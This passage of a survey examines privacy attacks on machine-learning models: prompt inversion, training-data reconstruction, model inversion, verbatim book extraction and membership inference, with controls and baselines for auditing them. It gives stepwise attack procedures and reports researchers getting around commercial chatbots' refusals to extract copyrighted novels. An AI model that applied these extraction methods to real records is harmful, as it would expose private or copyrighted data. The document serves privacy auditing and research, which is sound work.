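averaged over many prompts, where g₀ is the best single guess without y. One can find g₀ by training a second inverter with its input blanked out. Morris and colleagues came close to this in their smaller experiment, when they gave the inverter only the single most likely token and its probability. Token F1 was 17, against 60 with the full list. Giving it the ten most likely tokens produced exactly the same score, which suggests that the inverter was ignoring its input and writing much the same thing every time. On that reading, about 17 of the 60 points needed no output.

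A second control is to give the inverter y′, the output of a different prompt, and still compare its guess with x. The inverter is working under normal conditions because y′ is a genuine output, so any remaining score comes from what prompts have in common, such as stock phrases and typical length. But the wrong output also leads the inverter to write wrong details, so the score may be lower than that of the best blind guess. An auditor who uses only mismatched outputs could overstate how much the right output contributes. If y′ comes from a prompt on the same topic as x, the comparison shows whether the inverter recovers anything beyond the topic.

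None of the six papers in this section reports the mismatched-output control among its main results. Ye and colleagues ran the closest test. They took GPT-2's replies to 2,000 prompts, replaced some words with synonyms or random words, or changed their order, and measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to the true prompt given the altered reply. It fell sharply, which shows that recovery depends on the reply. But an altered reply still contains most of the original words, so the test doesn't give a baseline.

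Unusual prompts offer another check, because a decoder can't easily guess them. Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts and found that the inverter recovered 76% to 87% of country names but fewer than 2% of surnames. Countries are easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them and far more surnames, but a country may also affect the model's next word more than a surname does. Separating these explanations would require a blind baseline for each kind of detail. In one case, the prompt asked for the weekday of "01. 01" and the inverter wrote a request to convert "01/01/2018". The scoring counted the day as correct, although 1 January is a common example date.

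Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, ran the strictest version of this check by drawing every token of a prompt at random from a vocabulary of 50,257. The chance of guessing even a one-token prompt is then 1 in 50,257, so practically all successful recoveries must come from the output. Their method, SODA, doesn't train an inverter. It uses the target model's weights to search for a prompt that reproduces the observed output:

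1. Start with a blend of all tokens, equally weighted, at each position in the prompt.
2. Run the model on this blend and compare its output with the observed one.
3. Shift the weights in the direction that reduces the difference.
4. Check at each round whether the highest-weighted tokens reproduce the output. If the search gets stuck, restart it from random weights.

SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of 10,000 random prompts, each one to ten tokens long, from the scores that a small model, TinyStories-33M, gave to every possible first token of its output. A T5 inverter that Skapars and colleagues had trained on 400,000 random prompts recovered only 3.9% from the same scores. SODA's result shows that the scores contained enough information to recover the prompt in most of the cases where the T5 inverter failed. Trained inverters seem to depend heavily on prompts being predictable, though this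 one was small, with 60 million parameters.

SODA recovered 3.6% of the random prompts from 25 tokens of text without scores, and the T5 inverter recovered 0.5%. SODA recovered only 17% from 100 tokens of text even when the prompts were at most three tokens long. Adding the top token's score at each step raised this to 69%.

These figures show where the recovered information came from, but they don't predict success on ordinary prompts. SODA recovered 96% of short excerpts from children's stories, the kind of text the model had trained on. It recovered none of 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented private data, although it found 139 of the private tokens in them. SODA also requires the prompt's length. If it finds nothing, there may be no such prompt, the length may be wrong, or the search may have missed it.

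Most of the papers also tested inverters on prompts from collections not used in training. The exact recovery rate of Morris and colleagues' inverter fell from 27% to 10.5% on programming requests and 6% on questions people had asked a chatbot. The drop could mean that the inverter had been producing typical prompts rather than using the outputs, or that it worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of output. A blind baseline on each collection would help distinguish these explanations.

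### Matching the words and matching the meaning

Exact recovery of an unpredictable prompt is strong evidence that the output carried the prompt's precise wording. The evidence is weaker if the prompt is a common question, which an inverter might produce just because it is common. Failure to recover the exact wording is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since an inverter can reword the prompt and still get the secret right.

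Several papers therefore measure similarity of meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with 100 for identical texts. The score needs a baseline too, because unrelated prompts don't score zero. In Skapars and colleagues' test on text alone, one method recovered no token in the right position but still averaged 61.5. With the older similarity model that Morris and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 scored 75 when it guessed prompts from a few examples and the most likely next tokens, although its BLEU was below 3. Zhang and colleagues used the same similarity model and reported 84 on conversations that people had shared online, with a BLEU of 2.5. Their similarity score is only 9 points above GPT-3.5's. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because nearly every method scores high on it.

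Measures of meaning can also give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. After they tuned their inverter on 50 examples from one collection of system prompts, cosine similarity rose from 84 to 92, but the share of "yes" answers fell from 77% to 54.5%.

The right measure of recovery depends on the question. Someone who wants to copy a commercial chatbot needs only instructions that work like the original. In Ye and colleagues' test, GPT-4o rated the recovered system prompts 94 out of 100, though only 0.4% matched the originals exactly. The high rating suggests that the replies reveal what the assistant is for. It doesn't show that they carry concealed information, because an assistant's purpose is usually obvious to anyone who talks to it.

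Running a recovered prompt through the model again can confirm it only if the tester can see the output probabilities. Skapars and colleagues found no case in which a wrong prompt reproduced those probabilities. Many prompts can produce the same text, however, and Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both return "2". Suhail and colleagues sampled seven candidate prompts for one reply about competitors' prices, and the third was exactly right, but they could identify it only because they knew the original. An auditor who has planted one of 16 codenames also knows the original, and can check only whether the codename was recovered, against a baseline of 1 in 16.

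## Reconstructing training data from model outputs

The information concealed in a model's outputs can also be its training data. Statisticians faced this problem before language models existed, because they published tables computed from private records. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that many harmless-looking totals can together determine the individual records behind them.

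### How totals give away individual records

Suppose three people each have a private bit, which is 1 if the person has a certain disease and 0 if not. A hospital publishes only the totals for pairs. The total is 1 for the first and second person, 1 for the second and third, and 2 for the first and third. The first and third person must both have the disease, because their total is 2. The second person must not have it, because the total with the first person is only 1. The bits are therefore 1, 0, 1. Neither total of 1 would have revealed anyone's bit by itself.

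Adding noise to the totals makes reconstruction harder. If each published total could be off by one, six of the eight possible combinations of bits would fit the same three numbers. Dinur and Nissim worked out how much noise is needed to prevent reconstruction for n people. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain two versions of this result in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020).

In the first version, the attacker obtains the total for every possible group of people, with an error of at most αn in each, and then picks any set of bits whose totals are all within αn of the answers. This guess is wrong for at most 4αn people. If it were wrong for more, then more than 2αn people's bits would be wrong in the same direction, say guessed as 0 when the truth is 1. For the group made up of exactly those people, the true and guessed totals would differ by more than 2αn. That is impossible,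 because both totals are within αn of the published answer. If each answer is off by at most 5% of n, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the bits.

There are 2ⁿ possible groups, about 10³⁰ for a hundred people, so nobody could carry out this attack on a large dataset. The second version needs only a number of random groups proportional to n, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the bits quickly. However, it works only if the errors are well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so the errors in the totals must be well below 1% of the number of people.

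To prevent reconstruction, a publisher who answers roughly n random questions on a dataset of n people needs errors of at least about √n. A publisher who answers every possible question needs errors proportional to n. Some kinds of statistics, such as histograms, reveal less and need less noise.

Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe a publisher who throws away a random half of the records and computes all the totals from the rest. An attacker can learn nothing about the discarded half, so if zeros and ones are equally common, the attacker can get at most about 75% of all bits right. But the totals may still reveal everything about the people who remain.

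The attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial database system designed to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theorems call for.

### Model inversion

A trained model is also computed from many people's records, and anyone who can query it can collect many answers. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced the term model inversion for an attack on a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's actual dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The secret is the patient's gene variant. The attack works as follows:

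1. Write down every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts, trying each possible value for the gene variant and for anything else unknown.
2. Run the model on each record to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is higher if its values are common in the population and if the predicted dose is close to the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each gene variant, and choose the variant with the highest sum.

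As a formula, the score of a variant v is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

where the sum runs over all the completed records x that contain v. Here f(x) is the predicted dose, y is the actual dose, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the actual dose given the prediction. Each p is the frequency of one value in the population. Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent, which they rarely are, but an attacker who knows only the separate frequencies has no better starting point.

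Suppose 60% of patients have variant A and 40% have variant B, and everything else about a patient is known. The model predicts 5 mg a day with A and 3 mg with B, and the patient takes 3 mg. Suppose also that a real dose of 3 mg has probability 0.1 when the model predicts 5 mg and 0.4 when it predicts 3 mg. Multiplying these probabilities by the share of patients with each variant gives scores of 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B. The probability that the patient has B rises from 40% to 0.16/0.22, or 73%.

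Fredrikson and colleagues trained the dose model on 2,644 patients and then tried to infer those patients' genetic variants. For VKORC1, which has three variants, inversion was correct up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained directly to predict the variant was about five percentage points more accurate than inversion. For CYP2C9, inversion did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which is correct 75% of the time.

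This method tries every possible value of the unknown attributes, which is impossible for a photograph with thousands of pixels. For face recognition, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the exhaustive search with a gradual one. The attacker knows only a person's name and can use a model that returns its confidence that a picture shows that person:

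1. Start with a black image.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence in the target's name.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.
4. Repeat until the confidence is high enough or stops improving.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They showed each reconstructed face to online workers, who had to pick the same person from five photographs or say that the person wasn't there. For the simplest model, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five. Random guessing among the six answers would succeed about 17% of the time. The faces from the two more complex models were fainter or blurrier, and workers recognised them less often.

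### The imputation objection

These results show that the attacker learned something about a person, but it is less clear that the model leaked that person's record. In *Statistical Inference Considered Harmful* (2016), the computer scientist Frank McSherry argued that the warfarin attack is not necessarily a breach of privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) takes up the argument. The link between genes and dose is a scientific fact about all patients, so someone who knows it can infer a patient's genes from the dose whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. Filling in a missing value from general patterns is called imputation, and statisticians have used it for decades to complete survey data.

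Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on patients whose records the model was not trained on, and the results roughly separate the two sources of its success. Inversion of VKORC1 was three percentage points more accurate for the training patients than for the others, and this advantage persisted, on average, over 100 repetitions with different splits of the data. So of the 22 points by which the attack beat guessing, about 19 did not depend on the patient being in the training data.

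An experiment with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record can change the model much, supports the same conclusion. With enough noise, the attack was no more accurate for training patients than for other patients. At one such setting it still beat guessing by about five points, because the noise had not entirely hidden the link between gene and dose.

Comparing the attacker with someone who has the same prior knowledge but no access to the model answers the objection directly. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, made this comparison on US census data and on hospital records from Texas. In the hospital experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 patients to predict surgical procedures. The attacker knew everything about 10,000 of these patients except whether they were Hispanic, and had to name the 100 most likely to be.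 About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so a random selection would be right about 28% of the time.

One attacker had no access to the model and trained a separate network to impute ethnicity from a sample of other patients' complete records. A second could also query the model and see its confidence in each answer. A third could look inside the model and used the ten neurons whose activity correlated most closely with Hispanic ethnicity. The table shows the share of the 100 selected patients who were Hispanic.

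| Other patients' records known to the attacker | Imputation without the model | Querying the model | Looking inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference, since the results varied by four or five points between runs. All three attackers did far better than the 28% baseline for random selection, so an auditor who used only that baseline would have concluded that the model leaked data, though there was hardly any evidence that it did. In three of four tests of average accuracy, three earlier published attacks did worse than simply choosing the most common value.

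For an attacker with only 50 records, looking inside the model raised success from 24% to 50%. The attacker therefore learned something new from the model. But Jayaraman and Evans interpret most of this information as knowledge about the population, which the attacker could have obtained from a larger sample. They still count it as a privacy risk, because patterns in a hospital's data may not be public and can expose people who never contributed data.

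An auditor therefore needs two comparisons. The first compares the attacker's success at reconstruction with and without the model, which measures what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. The second compares success on training records with success on similar records outside the training data, which measures what the model reveals about its training data in particular. The second comparison is close to a membership test, which the next section covers.

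One of Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 attacks does well on the second comparison. It targeted decision trees trained on surveys about private life. A decision tree classifies people through a series of simple questions, and the published trees also listed how many survey respondents had followed each path. The attack used these counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether someone had admitted to cheating on a partner, with no false positives among the people in the training data. Its precision was much worse for people outside the data, and a general link between lifestyle and infidelity would not produce such a gap.

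### Extracting text word for word

A language model writes text, so it can reproduce a training document directly. In verbatim extraction, an auditor gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. The wording of a long passage is much harder to guess without having seen it than a patient's ethnicity, because the text could usually continue in several reasonable ways at each step.

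An auditor who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the passage. If x is the beginning and z₁ to z_k are the tokens that follow in the original, the extraction probability is

p = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × P(z_k | x, z₁, …, z_{k−1})

The extraction probability is the chance that the model, sampling each token from its predicted distribution, writes the whole continuation without a mistake. For a 50-token continuation, it is 36% if each token has probability 0.98, 0.5% if each has probability 0.9, and about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ if each has probability 1/16 (4 bits per token).

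Repeated sampling can extract a passage even when a single attempt is unlikely to produce it. If the passage has extraction probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a passage with a probability of 1% has an even chance of appearing within 69 attempts. A simpler test generates a single continuation by choosing the most probable token at each step. This test finds every passage with an extraction probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half. It can miss the 1% passage, because the continuation diverges if any token in the passage is not the model's most probable choice.

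In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied this measure to whole books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 42% of the first Harry Potter novel had an extraction probability above one half, compared with about 4% for Llama 1 65B, an older model of similar size. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel from 2009, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part.

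The contrast between the two novels makes it implausible that Llama 3.1 70B just writes fantasy prose well enough to guess 50 tokens at a time. A stricter control uses text that the model cannot have seen, such as a book published after its developers collected the training data. If passages from that book also had high extraction probabilities, the measure would be detecting predictability rather than memorization. For example, a model can correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers, a standard copyright notice or a Bible quotation without having seen the book in which it appears. To check a single passage, an auditor can give its beginning to a second model of similar ability that was not trained on the book. The second model represents an attacker who can use only imputation.

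Even a successful extraction with good controls doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Famous passages appear in reviews, fan sites and study guides as well as in the book. Extracting nearly every page would make these scattered sources a less likely explanation, but the training data may still have contained several complete copies.

Commercial chatbots usually don't reveal the probabilities this calculation needs, and their makers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues therefore measured how much of a book they could extract from four such systems from 2025. They first tested whether a system would continue a short passage, and if it did, they kept asking for more. Their score is the share of the book that appeared in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel,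 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% and Grok 3 scored 70% without any attempt to get around refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers worked around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached 96%, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. A control test with a novel published after the systems' training data had been collected failed at the first step.

The researchers used different settings for each system, so we can't use the four percentages to rank the systems by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's 4% is especially hard to interpret because the system began to refuse, and a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have continued.

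### Failed and average-looking reconstructions

As with hidden prompts, a failed reconstruction doesn't show that the data left no trace, because a better attack might have succeeded. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* attributes the poor results of earlier attacks on face recognition to weaknesses in the attacks, which made too little use of the target model, rather than to a lack of memorisation. A classifier identified the right person from only 45% of the faces those attacks had reconstructed.

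A defence can also stop one attack without removing the information. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the face model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, their attack no longer produced a recognisable face, but they did not test an attack adapted to rounded scores. A failed attack is more informative if the same attack succeeds on a positive control, such as a made-up record that the auditor added to the training data. Even then, the failure mainly rules out traces about as strong as the control's.

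Reconstructions that look typical are also weak evidence, because an image that gets the highest confidence for a name or category need not resemble any training example. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* describes an inversion of a model that sorts pictures into ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The results were unrecognisable or, at best, vaguely resembled an average of all the pictures in a category. Inversion had produced recognisable faces only because each category in the face model was a single person, so an average of the training pictures still looked like that person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that inverted features describe a whole category, unless the training examples are its only members.

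A sharp, realistic image can be just as misleading. The attack in *The Secret Revealer* trains an image generator on public pictures and uses it to guide the inversion. This improved the rate at which people could be identified from their reconstructed faces by about 75% over earlier work. The identification rate is evidence that information came from the target model, but the realism of the faces is not, because the generator had already learned what faces look like. To check which details came from the target model, an auditor could run the same generator with a model trained on other people and compare the results.

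The same reasoning applies to a single recovered detail. If 70% of a population has brown eyes, a correct answer of "brown" is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely if the record leaked as if it did not. A blind guess at a nine-digit account number would be right once in a billion attempts, so a correct answer can be up to a billion times as likely if the record leaked as if it did not.

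## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. The auditor already has the record and doesn't need to reconstruct it, but the result can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

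Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the test as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

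The baseline is one half. An attacker who could reconstruct training records could also win this game, by checking whether the record is among the reconstructions. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) therefore point out in *The Canary's Echo* that protection against membership inference implies protection against reconstruction. The reverse is not true, because a membership test can add up effects that are too small for reconstruction. In an experiment described below, training once on a document made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. This roughly triples the chance that the model writes a given 50-token passage from the document, but if that chance was 10⁻³⁰, verbatim extraction remains hopeless. Someone who has the whole document can still test for membership by averaging the effect over thousands of tokens.

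Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that an attack can identify training texts better than chance even when those texts are very hard to extract. They tested a small language model on a pool of texts, half of which were in its training data. Of the 1,000 texts their attack ranked most likely to be members, 713 were members, against about 500 expected by chance. Extracting even the easiest of these members would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

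### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a record, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But some records are easy for any model and can have a low loss even if they weren't in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss test on a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were in the training data.

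Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by finding out how other models behave on the same record:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a data pool, so that half of the models train on the record and half do not.
2. Take the probability p that each reference model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These scores follow a bell curve more closely than the probabilities do.
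3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score φ for the record, and divide the height of the first curve at φ by the height of the second.
5. Answer "yes" if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

With N(φ; μ, σ²) for the height at φ of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the ratio is

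Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose an easy picture has an average score of 6 among reference models trained with it and 4 among those trained without it, and all standard deviations are 1. If the target model's score is 6 (99.8% confidence), then Λ = e², or about 7. Suppose the averages for a difficult picture are 1 and −2, again with standard deviations of 1. If the target's score is 1 (73% confidence), then Λ = e^4.5, or about 90. The loss test would rank the easy picture as more likely to be a member, although the evidence for the difficult one is twelve times as strong.

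By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio finds at least as many members as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. This guarantee requires computing the ratio from everything the attacker can observe. LiRA reduces the model to a single score, so better attacks may exist.

LiRA takes a lot of compute because each new batch of records requires new reference models. A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's score would be among theirs. With one false alarm per thousand non-members, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full one.

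### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

The true-positive rate of a membership test is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Carlini and colleagues argue that a test should be judged by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reveals anyone's membership with confidence.

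Real attacks differ in the same way. On the ten-category pictures, LiRA and the loss test had similar accuracy, at 63.8% and 59.4%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss test found practically none.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Like accuracy, it averages over confident and unconfident decisions. This is a drawback for an auditor who has to identify a particular record as a member, but not for one who only wants to know whether the model's outputs depend on its training records. With enough trials, any AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that they do, provided that members and non-members do not differ in some other way.

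### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. A training method has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set E of possible results,

P(result in E | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E | D′) + δ

A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Now let E be the set of models for which an attack answers "yes" about the record in question. With the record in the data, the probability of E is the true-positive rate (TPR). Without it, the probability of E is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains, every membership attack must satisfy

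TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most 2.7% of members. An auditor can also turn the inequality around, so that an attack's success gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ = 0, then ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A developer's claim that ε is 1 would therefore be false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this method to show that an algorithm with a supposedly proved guarantee was flawed.

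The lower bound of 2.3 depends on knowing both rates exactly. *Debugging Differential Privacy* gives the extreme case of an attack that flags a single record, which happens to be a member. The measured false-positive rate is then zero, so one lucky guess makes the lower bound on ε infinite. Auditors therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval for the true-positive rate and the upper end for the false-positive rate. If the attack flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the 95% interval for the true-positive rate starts at 8.2% and the interval for the false-positive rate ends at 1.8%, so the lower bound on ε falls from 2.3 to about 1.5. With 10 of 100 members and 1 of 100 non-members, the intervals overlap and the audit gives no positive lower bound on ε.

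These intervals assume independent trials, but records from the same training run are not fully independent. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) proves that auditors can still use many records from one run if the analysis accounts for this dependence. As with failed reconstructions, a failed attack does not show that ε is small.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Developers of language models rarely choose at random which texts to include in the training data, and many don't publish that data. To test membership attacks, researchers have therefore compared texts that were probably in the training data with texts from elsewhere, often newer ones. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members.

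Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" classifiers, which try to separate members from non-members without querying any model. On WikiMIA, they looked for the latest date in each text and guessed "member" if it was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack found 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the text found 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best reported attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined. The table shows four of these benchmarks, with the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

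| Benchmark | What gave members away | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Dates and vocabulary | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv papers | Only older works cited | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the added preface, such as ".htm" instead of ".html" in a link | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI picture captions | Characters that the program used to translate non-members never produces | 2.5% | 8.9% |

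Careful matching did not always help. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a tag from one conference's template. Das and colleagues show that these benchmarks cannot distinguish an attack that extracts information from a model from one that only recognises old texts. The published attacks may still have extracted something from the models.

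Attacks do much worse when members and non-members come from the same source. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training collection, the Pile, has an official set of held-out texts. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC on the whole collection was between 0.51 and 0.56. They give two main reasons: the models made only about one pass over an enormous amount of text, and the held-out texts overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in training texts.

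The cleanest fix is to choose at random which records go into training. Members and non-members then don't differ systematically, so a blind classifier, which sees only the text and not the model's outputs, can't beat chance except by luck. If training is already over, an auditor can match members with similar non-members and check the result with a blind classifier. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, until a classifier based on words had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. On these texts, the best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately misaligning the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

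*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a third control, running the same test on a model that trained on none of the records. Any success on that model must come from differences between the groups of records, so only the additional success on the target model counts as evidence of membership.

### Language models under controlled conditions

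The near-chance results could mean that the attacks were too weak or that the models contained too little information to detect. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running LiRA at scale. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a collection of web text, and used 128 reference models per attack. When models trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for their size, the AUC was always below 0.7. Repeating the text made the attack more accurate. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model trained twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it. Stronger attacks can therefore beat chance on models trained the usual way, but only by a modest margin.

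Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the coin-flip experiment on a realistic training run. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the exact order in which the model received it. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining, replacing 0.135% of the original tokens with the chosen documents. They used the official model, which was trained on otherwise identical data, as the reference.

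The test scored each document by how much more probable it was under the new model than under the official one. It was tried on 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once into the training data. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If such a test screened a million documents at that threshold, and 2,000 of them were in the training data, it would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag 9,980, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

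Testing a collection gives much stronger evidence than testing a single record. With 13 matched pairs and a good reference model, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the inserted documents, at the usual 5% significance level. If the reference is instead the official model from before the final training stage, which an outsider could download, the test needs 87 pairs. Attacks without a reference model reached an AUC of at most 0.57. Repetition also makes documents easier to detect. Scientific papers inserted eight times were detectable in 79% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, although that estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

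The experiment also shows that comparing two models can mislead. Scientific papers that nobody had inserted became more probable too, because the new model had trained on many similar papers. Their log probability rose by an average of 0.042 per token, and inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. Someone who saw a paper's probability rise and had no matched non-members for comparison could easily conclude that the model had trained on that paper.

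A test on a finished model can miss a document that was in its training data if the model saw the document early in training. The effect of documents inserted early in the training run shrank to at most 21% of its peak by the end, as the model trained on other text.

### Marker records in synthetic text

These attacks on language models all use the model's probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's text output. The attacker repeatedly prompts the model with the beginning of a record and checks how many word sequences the continuations share with the original. Meeus and colleagues studied a case closer to concealed content, in which the attacker can't choose the prompts and sees only text that the model wrote for another purpose. Organisations may want to release such synthetic text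 in place of private records, believing that it reveals nothing about those records.

The researchers used marker records, known in the field as canaries, which an auditor adds to the training data in order to look for their traces later. The audit has six steps:

1. Take a private collection, here 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news items.
2. Prepare 1,000 markers and flip a coin for each. Insert the chosen ones 12 times each and leave out the rest.
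3. Train Mistral-7B, an existing language model, further on the result.
4. Prompt it with phrases such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" until it has written as many texts as the collection contained.
5. Count the word pairs in these synthetic texts, and use the counts to estimate how probable each marker is.
6. Divide this estimate by the average from four reference models, two trained with the marker and two without.

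For the fifth step, the estimated probability that word w follows word v is

P(w | v) = (C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs in the synthetic text, C(v) is the number of times v occurs, and V is the number of different words. The marker's probability is the product over all its word pairs. If a pair would otherwise be missing from the synthetic text, a single occurrence roughly doubles its estimate.

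The table compares this attack with one that can read the model's probabilities. "Ordinary" markers are real reviews or news items. "Unusual" markers are machine-written texts in which the next token is about as hard for the original model to predict as a choice among 250 equally likely tokens. The percentages are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Markers | AUC, model access | AUC, synthetic text only | Found, model access | Found, synthetic text only |
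|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 0.91 | 0.74 | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Unusual reviews | 1.00 | 0.62 | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary news | 0.99 | 0.68 | 94.1% | 5.0% |
| Unusual news | 1.00 | 0.65 | 95.5% | 4.9% |

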